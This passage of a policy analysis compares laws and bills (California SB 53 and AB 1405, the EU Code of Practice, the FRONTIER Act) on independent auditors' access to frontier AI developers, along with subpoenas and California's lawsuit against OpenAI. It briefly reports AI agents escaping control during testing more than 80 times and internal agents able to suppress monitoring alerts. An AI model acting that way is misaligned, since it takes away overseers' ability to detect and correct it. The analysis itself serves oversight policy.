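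From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law to register. An auditor may not assign anyone who held major responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). This rule would cover some of the staff moves between developers and evaluators that METR currently handles through disclosure.

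In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, Newsom moved the deadline for SB 813's criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and asked officials to study whether large developers should have to host verifiers in their labs. The resulting report, released in November, proposes that licensed verifiers continuously assess large developers, with sufficient access to their models, and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). The testing would cover every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These proposals are not yet law, and the legislature returns on December 7.

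Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test any model that poses a "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Companies could often qualify for the second exemption, because there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world.

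After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office. The public gets summaries of the company's own documents, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed rules on access are in a federal bill that has not become law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has Republican and Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to committee on July 23.

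The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally. Both kinds of reviewer could demand the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the job. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the company would then have to answer:

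1. The verifier sends its report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company cannot edit it first.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends that opinion to the Under Secretary. It also publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

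This comes close to the response commitment that no developer has yet made. Under the bill, a company would have to publish the verifier's recommendations but would only have to send its reply to the verifier and the government, so the public might not see it. The bill would punish a company for failing to reply, but not for declining to make the corrections. The campaign group Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

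The bill provides a stronger check on redactions than METR's agreement with Anthropic. If federal or state law officers think a company has removed too much, the Under Secretary can read the full report and decide. Under the agreement, METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, but nobody outside the company can overrule the company.

The table compares the bill with the rules in California, New York and the EU.

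| Rule | Who it covers | What an outsider may see | What the public gets | Duty to answer findings | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | What the company chooses to show | Safety framework; a report with each new model | None | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek state designation | What the developer chooses to show | The state's criteria for auditors | None | Loss of designation |
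| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | What the company chooses to show | Safety framework | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk | Models with few safeguards, chains of thought | Summaries, where needed | None in public | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
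| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Records, staff and systems needed to check compliance | Summary and redacted audit report | None | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Records, staff and systems needed to judge adequacy | Summary and redacted report, at least twice a year | 14 days, to the verifier | $1 million per violation per day |

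The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that earned $3 billion a month from a new model would take in about $100 million a day, so it could pay the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single continuing violation and keep 99% of it. The bill's other remedy, a court order to comply, would worry such a company more. The European fine grows with turnover, and 3% of $50 billion is $1.5 billion.

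### Protection for employees who talk

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it applies to reports they make to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act.

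Outside evaluators are not on SB 53's list of people employees may safely talk to. If a company dismissed an engineer for telling METR about a failing monitor, the law would probably not protect the engineer, although it could have if the engineer had told the attorney general the same thing. This is a poor fit for embedded evaluation, which depends on staff talking to evaluators long before a problem is serious enough for a prosecutor. According to CalMatters, California's November report recommends extending the protection to contractors and former employees. Adding registered evaluators to the list would help more with the problem that the October dismissals at OpenAI exposed.

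The federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which covers the bill she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, does not mention any.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The government can demand evidence that a company would not volunteer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies for unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas cover marketing material and documents about security incidents and safeguards,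 and that the FTC plans to question top executives. The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

The FTC also plans to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). METR could help investigators understand technical records, but it holds secrets that companies shared in confidence. If regulators come to use evaluators as a convenient way to get those secrets, companies will show evaluators less. Regulators could avoid most of the damage by demanding the records from the companies first.

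California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR had been unable to ask whether the Hugging Face attack was part of such a pattern.

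Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its testing practices are a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the claim that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

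The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, a very small amount for OpenAI. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from those practices. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, though a judge may keep trade secrets out of the public record.

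Lawsuits produce evidence slowly and usually start after something has gone wrong. They may also discourage candour. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A rival that had found the same fault and said nothing would have given Bonta less to quote. A legal duty to disclose would reduce this disadvantage for companies that disclose, because staying silent would be illegal.

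### Should the law require access?

Supporters of a mandate point out that companies now choose their evaluators and can dismiss them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". A mandate would also spread the costs and legal risks of admitting evaluators, which more secretive companies now avoid. But a mandate alone would not stop companies from choosing their evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to retain a verifier but let the developer decide which one. California's panel suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators.

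OpenAI, one of the largest developers, supported both California laws and called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws, arguing that a separate Californian system could add to the confusion while national and international standards for AI are still developing.

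Opponents are right that the methods are immature. Supporters reply that a law can guarantee access without prescribing tests, and the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers propose and update their own methods, so bad tests would not be written into law. However, the bill would also have verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which no existing test can establish. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a fix. Verifiers would therefore be tempted to recommend every precaution they could think of, which would make the important ones harder to pick out.

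Compulsory audits can also become box-ticking, particularly when the auditor checks a company against its own framework. A company that promises to "review incidents promptly" will pass more easily than one that promises to review them within 24 hours, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks. For the largest developers, the separate judgement of adequacy would limit it further.

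Cost is a weaker objection, at least to this bill. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it covers only a handful of companies and spares startups. A developer at the lower threshold spends about $333 million a year on AI development. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which would add between 0.1% and 0.2% to that spending. Compliance may be harder for small evaluators, which would have to obtain licences, document their finances and keep records for years.

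Giving more people access to secrets increases the risk of a leak, as METR's two security incidents in 2026 showed. The FRONTIER Act would let large developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and take no notes. A developer would also need only one verifier at a time, so it would not have to share its secrets with the whole industry. But the government could obtain every unredacted report, and a store of them would attract spies.

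The bill would also replace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to Trahan's office. General consumer law would still apply, so a state could sue over deceptive safety claims, but California could not adopt its panel's stricter plan for verifiers. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin reports that Congress is very unlikely to override state laws before the new session, and argues that California can act sooner than the federal government.

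Compulsory access will take time. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, the government would have until about July to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so some might not do so until the summer of 2028. The audits in Illinois also begin in 2028. Unless California moves faster, the companies' voluntary agreements will provide most of the outside scrutiny of American developers until then.
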